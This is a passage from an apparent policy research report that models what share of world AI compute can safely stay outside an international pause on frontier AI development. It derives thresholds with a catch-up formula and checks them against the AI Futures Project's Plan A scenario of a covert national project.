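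Some readers of METR's assessment expect the effect to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A holdout with a hundredth of the chips would advance much more slowly, but if the pause begins after most of the acceleration has happened, every holdout will start with AI that is more useful for research than if the pause had begun earlier.

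### Low, middle and high cases

The evidence supports a wide range of values for both alpha and q. In the table, q is an average over the time the holdout spends beyond the frontier, so it can include gains from automation.

| Case | alpha | q | v if r is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 |

The low case describes a small country or company with perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the frontier's research labor, little gain from automation and a strong need for large experiments. In the middle case, a national project starts with about a third of the frontier's research labor, and AI researchers make up the difference on average. The high case requires the holdout's AI researchers to do more research than all the frontier's researchers did before the pause, and to need few large experiments. In that case, a holdout would exceed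 the reference limit of 0.4 with a hundredth of the frontier's research compute.

If a developer with few chips invented a new kind of model that the leading companies had to copy, that would be evidence against the low case. Copies of OpenAI's reasoning models do not count. The low value of q would also become hard to defend if several dozen senior researchers left the leading companies for a holdout.

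A survey could change the middle value of alpha. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If most managers said that doubling compute alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, alpha would be closer to 0.7. If they said extra researchers would help much more than extra chips, it would be closer to 0.3. A randomized trial that gave teams different amounts of labor and compute would be more convincing, but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by varying AI labor instead of human labor.

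The high case depends mostly on automation. It would become more plausible if each point of capability raised research productivity by more than 15%, rather than 9%, because a holdout could then keep speeding up on the chips it already had.

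## Solving for the compute share that can stay outside

The safety condition limits how fast holdouts may advance, and the speed formula relates that speed to the chips they have. Combining the two gives the largest share of world compute that can stay outside a pause of a given length. The combined model is original to this report and only illustrative, since nobody has fitted it to data, but it shows which assumptions lead to which thresholds.

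### The algebra

The safety condition is:

L + G/v ≥ P + R

Subtracting L from both sides gives:

G/v ≥ P + R − L

The right side is the number of years holdouts must spend beyond the paused frontier without reaching the danger line. If it is zero or less, any speed is safe. Otherwise, multiplying both sides by v and dividing by P + R − L gives the speed limit:

v ≤ G/(P + R − L)

The speed formula is v = q × r^alpha, where r is the holdouts' research compute as a fraction of the research compute that advanced the frontier before the pause. Putting it in place of v gives:

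q × r^alpha ≤ G/(P + R − L)

Dividing by q leaves:

r^alpha ≤ G/(q × (P + R − L))

Raising both sides to the power 1/alpha cancels the exponent on the left:

r ≤ [G/(q × (P + R − L))]^(1/alpha)

In the reference case, L and R are both one year and cancel out, G is 2, and q is 1, so the speed limit is 2/P, or 0.4 for a five-year pause. If alpha is 0.5, the exponent 1/alpha is 2, so the highest safe r is 0.4 squared, or 0.16.

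An activation threshold covers all AI chips, while r covers only those used for research. For now, we assume that all the world's compute helped advance the frontier, and that holdouts use the same fraction of their chips for research as everyone else did before the pause. Then r equals the holdouts' share of world compute when the pause begins, and the tolerated share is the highest safe value of r.

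| Pause | Highest safe v | Tolerated share, alpha 0.5 | Threshold | Tolerated share, alpha 0.3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.67 | 44% | 56% | 26% | 74% |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 16% | 84% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 4% | 96% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

For a five-year pause, the threshold is close to 80% at one value of alpha and close to 95% at the other. People who agree on the danger line, the length of the pause and the time needed to respond could still propose thresholds this far apart if they disagree about alpha, which reflects how much a shortage of chips slows research. The evidence on alpha is too weak to settle that disagreement.

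Whether China has to join depends on which limit applies. China has about 10% of world compute, which is within the 16% limit but far above the 4.7% one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower figure for Chinese companies, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but even that is slightly above the stricter limit. With 10% of world compute outside, the pause in the reference case can last 6.3 years at an alpha of 0.5 and four years at 0.3.

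In the reference case, pauses of two years or less have no threshold because the speed limit is 1 or more. Even holdouts moving as fast as the old frontier would not reach the danger line before participants could respond.

### Whose research to compare the holdouts with

These tolerated shares treat all the world's AI compute as one research effort. If progress instead came from developers working separately, the holdouts would need to match only one of them to advance as fast as the frontier did before the pause. Suppose each leading developer has 10% of world compute. A holdout with 1.6% of world compute then has 16% as much as a leading developer, so its r is 0.16. Every tolerated share in the table must therefore be divided by ten, and the five-year threshold rises to 98.4% at an alpha of 0.5 and 99.5% at 0.3.

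Ten percent is about right for the largest developer's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives lower median estimates for the other leading developers: about 1.6 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 600,000 for SpaceX's AI division. With OpenAI's 1.7 million, the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the reference stock.

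This suggests a third comparison, which treats the five leading developers as a single group. The table shows all three comparisons for a five-year pause, with the thresholds in parentheses.

| Comparison group | Tolerated share, alpha 0.5 | Tolerated share, alpha 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI compute | 16% (84%) | 4.7% (95.3%) |
| The five leading developers together | 4.9% (95.1%) | 1.4% (98.6%) |
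| One developer with 10% of world compute | 1.6% (98.4%) | 0.5% (99.5%) |

The comparison with all the world's compute probably overstates the share that can safely stay outside the pause. Much of that compute runs systems that do nothing to advance frontier AI, such as the software that chooses posts and ads on Instagram. So 16% is safe only if the holdouts also keep most of their chips on such work, which a government trying to overtake the paused frontier would not do.

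Whether to count the five developers as one group depends on how much they learn from each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once, so each laboratory's research advances a frontier they all share. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

The quick copying of OpenAI's first reasoning model suggests that ideas in frontier AI spread even when the inventor does not explain them. But laboratories also guard what they know. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report would make little sense if its rivals already knew what it removed, and Kaplan writes that laboratories rarely share even data on their pretraining loss.

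Separate laboratories also repeat each other's work. Ten laboratories that test the same idea in secret learn little more than one would. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect, so doubling total research effort in the model less than doubles the rate of progress.

An analyst could choose between the comparisons by estimating how fast the frontier would have moved with only one leading developer. If it would have moved half as fast, and alpha is 0.5, then the frontier actually moved as fast as a single developer with four times the compute would have, because the square root of four is two. The tolerated share is then four times 1.6%, or 6.4%, and the threshold is 93.6%.

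Treating the five developers as one group seems to fit progress up to 2026 best, because each has used others' ideas while running its own experiments. If secrecy increases before a pause begins, the single-developer comparison will fit better.

Both narrower comparisons still assume that holdouts and leading developers use the same fraction of their chips for research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve customers. A holdout that used all its chips for research would have twice the r of a same-sized holdout that split them as OpenAI did, which would halve the tolerated share, from 4.9% to about 2.5% in the five-developer comparison. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would let analysts replace this assumption with figures.

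Leading developers' share of world compute is also changing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, reaching 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. If one developer had 20% of world compute when the pause began, the five-year tolerated share at an alpha of 0.5 would be 3.2% instead of 1.6%. Waiting for a developer's share to rise would not make a pause easier to start, because G would shrink in the meantime.

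### If the holdouts keep adding chips

So far the holdouts' compute has stayed constant. Suppose instead that it grows 1.5-fold a year from the moment they reach the paused frontier. After t years beyond the frontier, their research compute is r × 1.5^t, and their speed is:

v(t) = q × (r × 1.5^t)^alpha = q × r^alpha × 1.5^(alpha × t)

The progress they make is the area under this curve. Writing T for P + R − L, the years they have beyond the frontier, the progress is:

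∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt = q × r^alpha × (1.5^(alpha × T) − 1)/(alpha × ln 1.5)

This must not exceed G. Solving for r as before gives:

r ≤ [G × alpha × ln 1.5/(q × (1.5^(alpha × T) − 1))]^(1/alpha)

In the reference case, the pause lasts five years (T = 5) and alpha is 0.5. The term 1.5^2.5 is 2.756, and 0.5 × ln 1.5 is 0.2027, so the fraction in the integral is 1.756/0.2027, or 8.66. With constant compute it would be 5. The holdouts' starting speed can therefore be at most 2/8.66, or 0.231, so r can be at most 0.231 squared, or 0.053.

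The share of compute that can stay outside the pause falls from 16% to about 5.3%, so the share that must be inside rises from 84% to 94.7%. The holdouts start with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and have about 8 million five years later. By then they are advancing at 0.64 times the frontier's old speed, which is above the limit of 0.4 for constant compute. Their average is still 0.4 because they start slowly.

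| Pause | Alpha 0.5, constant compute | Alpha 0.5, growing 1.5-fold a year | Alpha 0.3, constant compute | Alpha 0.3, growing 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 44% | 23% | 26% | 14% |
| 5 years | 16% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 years | 4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Growth of 1.5-fold a year is slow compared with the market, where Epoch AI finds quarterly additions growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the holdouts' stock grew that fast, the five-year tolerated share at an alpha of 0.5 would be 1.1%. If a holdout depended on smuggling and a small domestic supply, its stock might only double in five years, and the tolerated share would be 11%.

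Gan uses the same kind of integral in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to work out when a laboratory reaches a milestone. If compute doubles every six months and alpha is 0.5, halving the share of compute a laboratory spends on research, from 50% to 25%, delays the milestone only from 18 months to 22, because the laboratory soon has more chips. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives an example with the same growth rate in which a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Limiting the laboratory to a small share of its compute therefore gives poor protection in a long pause if the total is growing quickly.

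The 5.3% is the holdouts' compute when they reach the frontier, one year into the pause. If their stock also grows 1.5-fold during that first year, they can have only 3.6% when the pause begins. More chips would also help them catch up sooner. In Gan's model of two rival countries, where compute doubles every six months, a follower that starts advancing in secret on the first day of a pause takes 12 months to reach the leader. If it waits two years to start, it then takes less than six months.

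Other models imply that holdouts with a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the long-run pace of progress to compute growth. Halving that growth cuts the growth in the length of tasks AI can do by 45% to 50%. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training runs and experiments by the same proportion, so they do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run. A holdout that doubles the compute in its training runs without adding chips can do only half as many of these experiments.

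If these models are right, the constant-compute figures are too strict, especially for a ten-year pause. Automated research could offset the slowdown, and the formula represents both effects only through the average value of q.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from a five-year pause with constant compute, an alpha of 0.5 and all the world's compute as the comparison, then changes one input at a time. The ranges come from the evidence in the earlier sections. The range for G runs from one year, if AI that improves itself is that close, to three and a half years, the slowest forecast for fully automated coding.

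| Input | Range | Tolerated share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and automation (q) | 2 to 0.3 | 4% to no limit | 96 points |
| Distance to the danger line (G) | 1 to 3.5 years | 4% to 49% | 45 points |
| Compute elasticity (alpha) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 4.7% to 27% | 22 points |
| Time to catch up (L) | 0 to 2 years | 11% to 25% | 14 points |
| Time to respond (R) | 2 years to 3 months | 11% to 22% | 11 points |

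"No limit" means that holdouts with a q of 0.3 would stay below the speed limit of 0.4 even with as much research compute as the world had before the pause.

The ranking partly reflects how wide the ranges are, so we also changed each input by the same proportion, one tenth. Lowering q raises the tolerated share from 16% to 19.8%, raising G gives 19.4%, and raising alpha gives 18.9%. Either raising L or lowering R gives only 16.7%. The order stays the same, but the effects of q, G and alpha are now almost equal.

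G and q have large effects because of the exponent. At an alpha of 0.5, r depends on the square of G/q, so doubling G quadruples the tolerated share. At an alpha of 0.3, doubling G multiplies the share by ten. L and R matter less because the formula adds them to a five-year pause. Adding a year to L has the same effect as cutting a year from R or from the pause.

There is some reason to think q is low for a country such as China. In Gan's model of rival countries, the follower's own research runs at 0.13 times the leader's speed. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, which would give a speed of 0.37 if alpha were 0.5 and q were 1. A speed of 0.13 therefore implies a q of about 0.35, and in the reference case there is no limit on outside compute when q is below 0.4. But Gan derived the 0.13 from the AI Futures Project's judgments about how far behind China is and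 how long it would take to catch up, so it is not an independent measurement. q would also not stay that low for long if AI took over most of the research.

Delay also makes a safe pause harder to achieve because it can reduce G. If a year's delay cuts G from two years to one, the tolerated share for a five-year pause falls from 16% to 4%, so a coalition needs 96% of world compute instead of 84%.

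### What security and chip controls are worth

Participants can lower the threshold by making holdouts slower to catch up or by leaving them fewer chips. If better security adds a year to L, the speed limit for a five-year pause rises to 0.5. At an alpha of 0.5, this raises the tolerated share from 16% to 25%, so the threshold falls from 84% to 75%.

Now suppose export controls leave non-signers with half the chips they would otherwise have had, and participants buy the other half. Non-signers that would have held 32% of world compute then hold 16%, which is within the limit. The pause can therefore begin with countries that would have held 68% of world compute without the controls, 16 points less than the share needed if there were no controls.

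| Measure | Threshold, alpha 0.5 | Threshold, alpha 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84% | 95.3% |
| A year added to L | 75% (9 points lower) | 90.1% (5.2 points lower) |
| Holdouts' chips halved | 68% (16 points lower) | 90.6% (4.7 points lower) |

Halving the chips does more than an extra year of catching up if alpha is above about 0.32. Below that, the extra year does more because a shortage of chips slows research so little. Each gain is a tenth as large when measured against a single developer, so adding a year to L lowers the threshold by only 0.9 points at an alpha of 0.5.

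Adding a year to L would be difficult. In Gan's model of rival countries, halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads to the follower lengthens the catch-up time by only 2.9 months, which is worth 1.7 points in the reference case. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. At an alpha of 0.5, halving the follower's chips would slow its research by slightly more than a quarter. Chip controls therefore also lengthen L a little, so the 16 points slightly understate their effect.

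Halving the holdouts' chips would be hard too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, so even stopping all smuggling through 2025 would not have halved it. Removing a third of the holdouts' chips makes a difference of eight points. Chips already in a holdout's hands would take too long to wear out, so controls work best if they begin well before the pause.

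### What it means for a threshold to follow from the model

A threshold is derived from a catch-up model if someone can state the inputs that produce it and it changes when those inputs change. *AI Breakout Time*, the proposal modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, derives its limits from a minimum time in the same way.

We can also work backward from a proposed threshold to find the longest pause it would keep safe. If L and R are equal, the longest safe pause is G/v. The table uses the reference case with constant compute.

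| Threshold | All world compute, alpha 0.5 | All world compute, alpha 0.3 | One developer, alpha 0.5 | One developer, alpha 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 95% | 8.9 years | 4.9 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 99% | 20 years | 8.0 years | 6.3 years | 4.0 years |

An 80% threshold is therefore reasonable for a pause of about a year and a half, even if holdouts need only compete with a single developer. For a five-year pause, it is slightly too low on the most favorable assumptions shown and far too low on the others. Signers can't judge the risk of a pledge that gives a percentage but not the length of the pause.

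In the model, a coalition that falls short has two options. Suppose it plans a five-year pause with an 84% threshold but reaches 84% a year later than expected, when G has fallen to one year and the danger line is that much closer. It can wait until it has 96%, while G keeps shrinking, or it can begin at once and limit the pause to two and a half years, the longest that 84% remains safe at that G. A pledge could allow for this by making the length of the pause depend on G when the pause begins.

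## Testing the calculation against a published estimate of a covert project

All the thresholds so far depend on alpha, which nobody has measured directly. The most detailed public estimate to check it against is a July 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project of what a covert project could achieve with a small amount of unmonitored compute. A covert project here is a secret AI program run by a government that has signed a deal to slow AI down.

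### What Plan A proposes

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The two governments track nearly all AI chips and inspect each other's data centers, and companies publish their research. AI keeps improving, within a limit that the two countries raise together, until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. Development then pauses while those AIs work on how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

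Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a military project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. The plan has an end date partly because a deal that lasted for several decades would give such a project time to succeed.

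### The covert project's chips and dates

The group estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. They assume that both governments act competently.

In the scenario's branch on cheating, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research. That total is ten times the stock of March 2026. To reach it, the stock would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year, slightly slower than the recent rate.

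The project's 500,000 H100e are 0.25% of the 2029 stock. They are fewer than the 660,000 that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The group's own median estimate of what China could divert is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection.

A reader who commented on the scenario calculated that the covert project would build AI that outperforms top experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. In an open race, superintelligence would arrive in about 2031, a year after the deal takes full effect. The covert project would therefore need about 14 years to do what the leading companies would have done in one. An author replied with an explanation for the gap and did not dispute the dates.

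### The elasticity this implies

Half of 200 million is 100 million, so the project has 0.005 times the compute that was advancing the frontier. Its relative speed is 1/14, or 0.07. If q is 1, the speed formula gives:

0.005^alpha = 1/14

alpha = ln 14/ln 200 ≈ 0.5

This matches the middle value of alpha, but it is a rough inference from rounded figures and one reader's dates, not a number taken from the group's model. The match is also weaker evidence because the two estimates are not independent. Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote the scenario, and his guess of 0.45 is part of the evidence for the middle value.

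The inference also leaves out several things that would change the answer. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Implied alpha |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 |
| The frontier's research compute doubled between early 2029 and the pause | 0.44 |
| A tenth of the project's remaining chips fail each year, with no replacements | 0.44 |
| Two years' worth of work remained at the pause | 0.37 |
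| The project has weaker researchers (q is 0.5) | 0.37 |
| Published research supplies half the progress | 0.63 |
| The right comparison is one laboratory with 30 times the project's compute | 0.78 |

The assumption that two years' worth of work remained has some support. One author says the deal in the scenario begins a year before AI fully automates coding, which suggests that superintelligence was more than a year away. The last row uses the team's statement, in another reply, that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that means a thirtieth of a single laboratory's compute, and laboratories learn little from each other, the same 14 years imply that compute matters much more.

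The 14 years also reflect a covert project's shortage of chips both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Companies in an open race would have plenty for both and would keep adding more. Most of the other evidence on alpha comes from research that people still largely direct, so the two values of 0.5 may not measure quite the same thing.

### Why one year's work could take more than ten

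The reader who worked out the dates was baffled that a determined government would need until 2044 to reach superintelligence if it was only a year away when the deal began. The author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project would have far less of it than a typical one.

That answer is reasonable if alpha is about 0.5, but it is very sensitive to alpha. The next table shows how long a covert project would need to make one year's worth of frontier progress. It assumes that 100 million H100e were advancing the frontier, that q is 1, and that the project keeps all its chips and learns nothing from outside.

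| Covert project's compute | Share of world compute | Years if alpha is 0.3 | Years if alpha is 0.5 | Years if alpha is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 0.1% | 6 | 22 | 78 |
| 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 2.8 million H100e | 1.4% | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the group's 80% range. At an alpha of 0.5, the project would need 22 years at one end of the range and six at the other. With the group's median of 1.5 million H100e, it would need about eight years, compared with 14 in the branch, so the branch describes a fairly weak covert project.

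In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gives a more general reply to people who fear small projects, arguing that anyone who thinks a tiny project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main companies to get there in a few months. The formula gives a similar result. At an alpha of 0.5, a project with 0.005 of the frontier's compute would need two years to do what the frontier could do in about seven weeks.

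His argument is a good reason to worry more about an unrestricted race, but it does not make a pause safer, because a danger line only seven weeks away would leave almost no compute that could safely stay outside the pause. His argument also depends on compute mattering a good deal. If alpha were 0.1, the same two-year project would do work that took frontier developers more than a year.

### How much published research helps

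Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models, so a covert project could read about nearly every new method. Plan A's main defense is to let AI improve mostly through more compute, which a covert project cannot copy. Regulators in the scenario also steer companies toward improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of practice tasks or methods that work only at large scale. The AI Futures Project accepts that some algorithmic progress will continue anyway and includes it in its model.

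Regulators might not be able to hold back algorithmic progress. One commenter imagined an understaffed agency trying to judge a foreign company's small improvement while rivals were already copying it, and concluded that such rules could not slow progress by more than half. A podcast host who joined the discussion said that Romeo Dean, another author, agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness alone would not discourage enough research.

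Even a little outside help would greatly shorten a project this slow. With only its own chips and staff, the project advances at 0.07 times the frontier's pre-pause speed. If research published by the pause's participants added another 0.1, more than the project contributes itself, it would advance at 0.17 and finish in about six years instead of 14.

Access to the participants' models could help the project even more. The reader asked why it should spend years building expert-level AI when such AI would be in use everywhere by the mid-2030s. In a separate discussion, the team told another commenter that monitoring would make it very hard to use legal models for secret AI research. Whether monitoring would work matters a great deal because, on the reader's dates, the project needs 13 years to reach expert level and only one more to reach superintelligence. If it obtained an expert-level model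 in 2035, it might finish in 2036.

A smooth formula cannot represent a sudden breakthrough either. Another commenter expects open research to produce a learning method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The team thinks such discoveries are rare, since people have long looked for brain-like designs without success. If one appeared, any estimate based on the project's share of compute would be useless.

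### Whether the participants lose their lead

The same reader suspected that the deal would use up America's whole lead. Plan A deliberately gives up much of that lead by letting other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly. The group thinks China could catch up within about a year of an American halt. The author replied that by 2040, better verification would make the governments very confident that no covert project existed, so no secret rival would be waiting to overtake them.

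That may reassure a government that fears a hidden superintelligence, but not one that wants to stay ahead. Another reader pointed out that if the deal collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence, where previously only one or two could.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the covert project succeeds at less than 10% and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. A reader objected that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would slow America down. The objection has some force as a reason a government might try to cheat, but it does not raise the chance that the attempt succeeds.

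The group does not claim much precision. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the subject among those that most need more research. They think the deal itself is a bigger weakness, and they put the chance that it dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040 at about 50%.

### Why an open holdout is more dangerous

A cheating signatory has to keep its project small enough to stay secret, while a holdout that never signed can build data centers in the open, recruit publicly and buy whatever chips anyone will sell it. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project low odds partly because somebody might discover it, and a holdout doesn't face that risk.

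A country that stays outside a pause can also have far more compute than a covert project. If it had 10% of the world's compute and used half of it for research, as the world does in the scenario, it would have a tenth of the frontier's research compute. At an alpha of 0.5, it would do a year's worth of frontier work in about three years, or two and a half if its stock grew 1.5-fold a year. The implied alpha therefore still applies if China stays outside a pause, but the 14-year figure does not.

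A covert project's chips still count toward the tolerated share. If progress depends on separate laboratories, the tolerated share for a five-year pause is 1.6% at an alpha of 0.5. A signatory that diverted 1.4% of world compute would use up nearly all of that share, leaving 0.2% for open holdouts.

### A full stop and a managed slowdown

Participants in Plan A keep making progress for most of the deal. Kokotajlo argues that they can adjust their pace to stay ahead of a possible covert project, but shouldn't go too fast, because the project is probably copying them. To stay ahead of a project that advances at 0.07 times the old speed, they need less progress each year than they used to make in a month.

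Plan A spreads about one year's work over ten, an average speed of 0.1. That keeps the participants ahead of a covert project with 500,000 H100e only if alpha is above about 0.43. At an alpha of 0.3, the project would move at 0.2 and reach superintelligence in about 2035, five years before the participants. If the project had 1.5 million H100e, alpha would have to be above 0.55. Plan A is therefore safe against an undetected project only if compute matters about as much as the plan assumes.

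A managed slowdown also has a drawback that a full stop avoids, because the participants themselves approach the danger line and have to be sure that their safety research keeps up.

Under a full stop, even a slow project eventually pulls ahead. A project that started at the paused frontier and progressed at a rate of 0.07 would be more than eight months' worth of progress ahead after ten years. Kokotajlo acknowledged this when a commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario proposed destroying most AI chips and the factories that make them. He thought the idea might be as good as Plan A or better. But he said that a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain a strategic advantage under a full stop, whereas it would gain little under Plan A. He imagined such a project in 2040 with algorithms ten to a hundred times better than in 2030, and only a few years from completely automating AI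 research.

Kokotajlo's example gives another rough check on alpha. If "a few years" means three, and superintelligence follows three years after that, the project takes 16 years and finishes in 2046. With 100,000 H100e, that implies an alpha of 0.4. If each of the project's chips were worth five H100s, alpha would be 0.52. However, Kokotajlo was describing a possibility, and said it was not obvious how such a situation would turn out.

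The commenter gave several reasons to worry less about covert projects under a full stop. Most AI chips may fail after about five years, and a country without new supplies couldn't replace them. In the formula, if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 H100e would need 26 years instead of 14. If a fifth failed each year, it would never finish unless better methods or automation made up for the losses. A secret superintelligence might also achieve less in a world with few data centers and robots to take over, because building more would attract attention.

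For a five-year pause, the start date matters as much as the type of pause. Suppose a signatory starts a covert project at the paused frontier with 500,000 H100e, and participants need a year to respond after the pause ends. Measured against the 2029 frontier, the project makes five months' worth of progress in those six years if alpha is 0.5 and about 15 months' worth if it is 0.3, both short of a danger line two years of progress away.

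If the pause had begun with the 20 million H100e that existed in March 2026, and half had been used for research, the same project would have had a twentieth of the frontier's research compute. It would have made 16 months' worth of progress at an alpha of 0.5. At an alpha of 0.3, it would have made almost two and a half years' worth and exceeded the limit.

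## Deciding whether a share of world compute is the right condition

A percentage of world compute shows how many chips are outside a pause, but not who controls them. Suppose 10% of the reference stock, or 2 million H100e, stays outside. One state with first-rate developers might hold all of it, or twenty states with no strong developers might hold 100,000 H100e each. Both cases meet a 90% activation threshold.

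One of the two cases is much more dangerous than the other. The table applies the speed formula, using the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100e as the comparison. The other inputs, including one year to catch up, are the same as in the reference case.

| Who holds the 10% | q | Years to the danger line, alpha 0.5 | Years to the danger line, alpha 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with strong developers | 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
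| Twenty weak states, working separately | 0.3 | 53 | 24 |
| Twenty weak states, pooling their chips | 0.3 | 13 | 10 |
| Twenty states that pool chips and recruit strong developers | 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The reference case requires a pause of at least six years, but the single state reaches the danger line before the pause ends. The twenty states working separately need decades to reach it. They would probably take longer than the table shows, because countries without strong developers would need more than a year to catch up.

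The twenty states become as dangerous as the one state only if they combine their chips and hire people who can use them. They would not have to move the chips, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many supercomputers can be used remotely. One developer could rent capacity in all twenty states.

Measuring compute by who owns it can also be misleading. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Those five companies could satisfy a 70% threshold even if OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, refused to join. The pause would then depend on whether the owners were willing to cut off some of their largest customers.

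### Harms that add up and harms one holdout can cause alone

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), which asks how separate efforts combine into a shared benefit. Usually the efforts add up. But he imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the height of the others makes no difference.

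Scott Barrett applied the idea to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, and a tonne avoided in one country does as much good as a tonne avoided in any other. Smallpox eradication was more like the dikes, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it.

The percentage of world compute left outside an AI pause is a poor measure of the danger unless it is very small, because one holdout can cause the harm alone. Percentages suit a climate treaty fairly well because each country's emissions add to the total harm.

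The incentives also differ from those on Hirshleifer's island. A citizen with a low dike gets flooded along with everyone else, and so has a good reason to raise it. But a country that stays outside the pause may expect to gain by moving ahead, at least if its government doubts that advanced AI is dangerous.

The smaller holdouts still matter, because they can learn from each other and because the estimate could be wrong for any one of them. If each of twenty holdouts had an independent 2% chance of reaching the danger line during the pause, the chance of at least one reaching it would be 33%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the main uncertainties affect all of them together. If alpha is lower than expected, for example, all twenty would move faster.

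### Which countries each percentage requires

According to Epoch AI, the United States has 72% of AI compute and China about 10%, which leaves 18% for everyone else. A treaty would cover either all of a country's compute or none of it, so many different percentage thresholds would require the same members.

| Threshold | Who could meet it |
|---|---|
| Up to 72% | The United States alone |
| 73% to 82% | The United States and China, or the United States and some other countries |
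| 83% to 90% | The United States, China and some others, or the United States and most of the others without China |
| Above 90% | Only a coalition with the United States, China and about half or more of the compute elsewhere |

If the United States and China both sign, a threshold of 73% has the same effect as one of 82%. But raising the threshold from 90% to 91% means it can't be met without China.

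How much of the world's compute a treaty can cover without China depends on how the treaty counts compute. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, and it had 15% of the performance of large clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of that year. China therefore becomes indispensable when the required share passes a threshold somewhere between about 82% and 95%.

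The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's range for those would put China's share between about 6.5% and 13%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about the rest. The most important question for a treaty that sets a percentage is how to count the compute, so the treaty would need to specify a method.

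The shares also change. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. On that assumption, the rest of the world could not meet a 90% threshold without China in 2031, though it could just do so in 2026.

A country's share of chips also doesn't show how much frontier AI it develops. Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Other countries have 18% of the chips but train almost none of these models.

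Some countries matter more for their role in the chip supply chain than for the compute they hold. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that South Korea has no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Its signature would therefore add little to a compute threshold. But two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory are Korean, so South Korea could do a great deal to stop a holdout from getting new chips.

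### How other agreements chose their numbers

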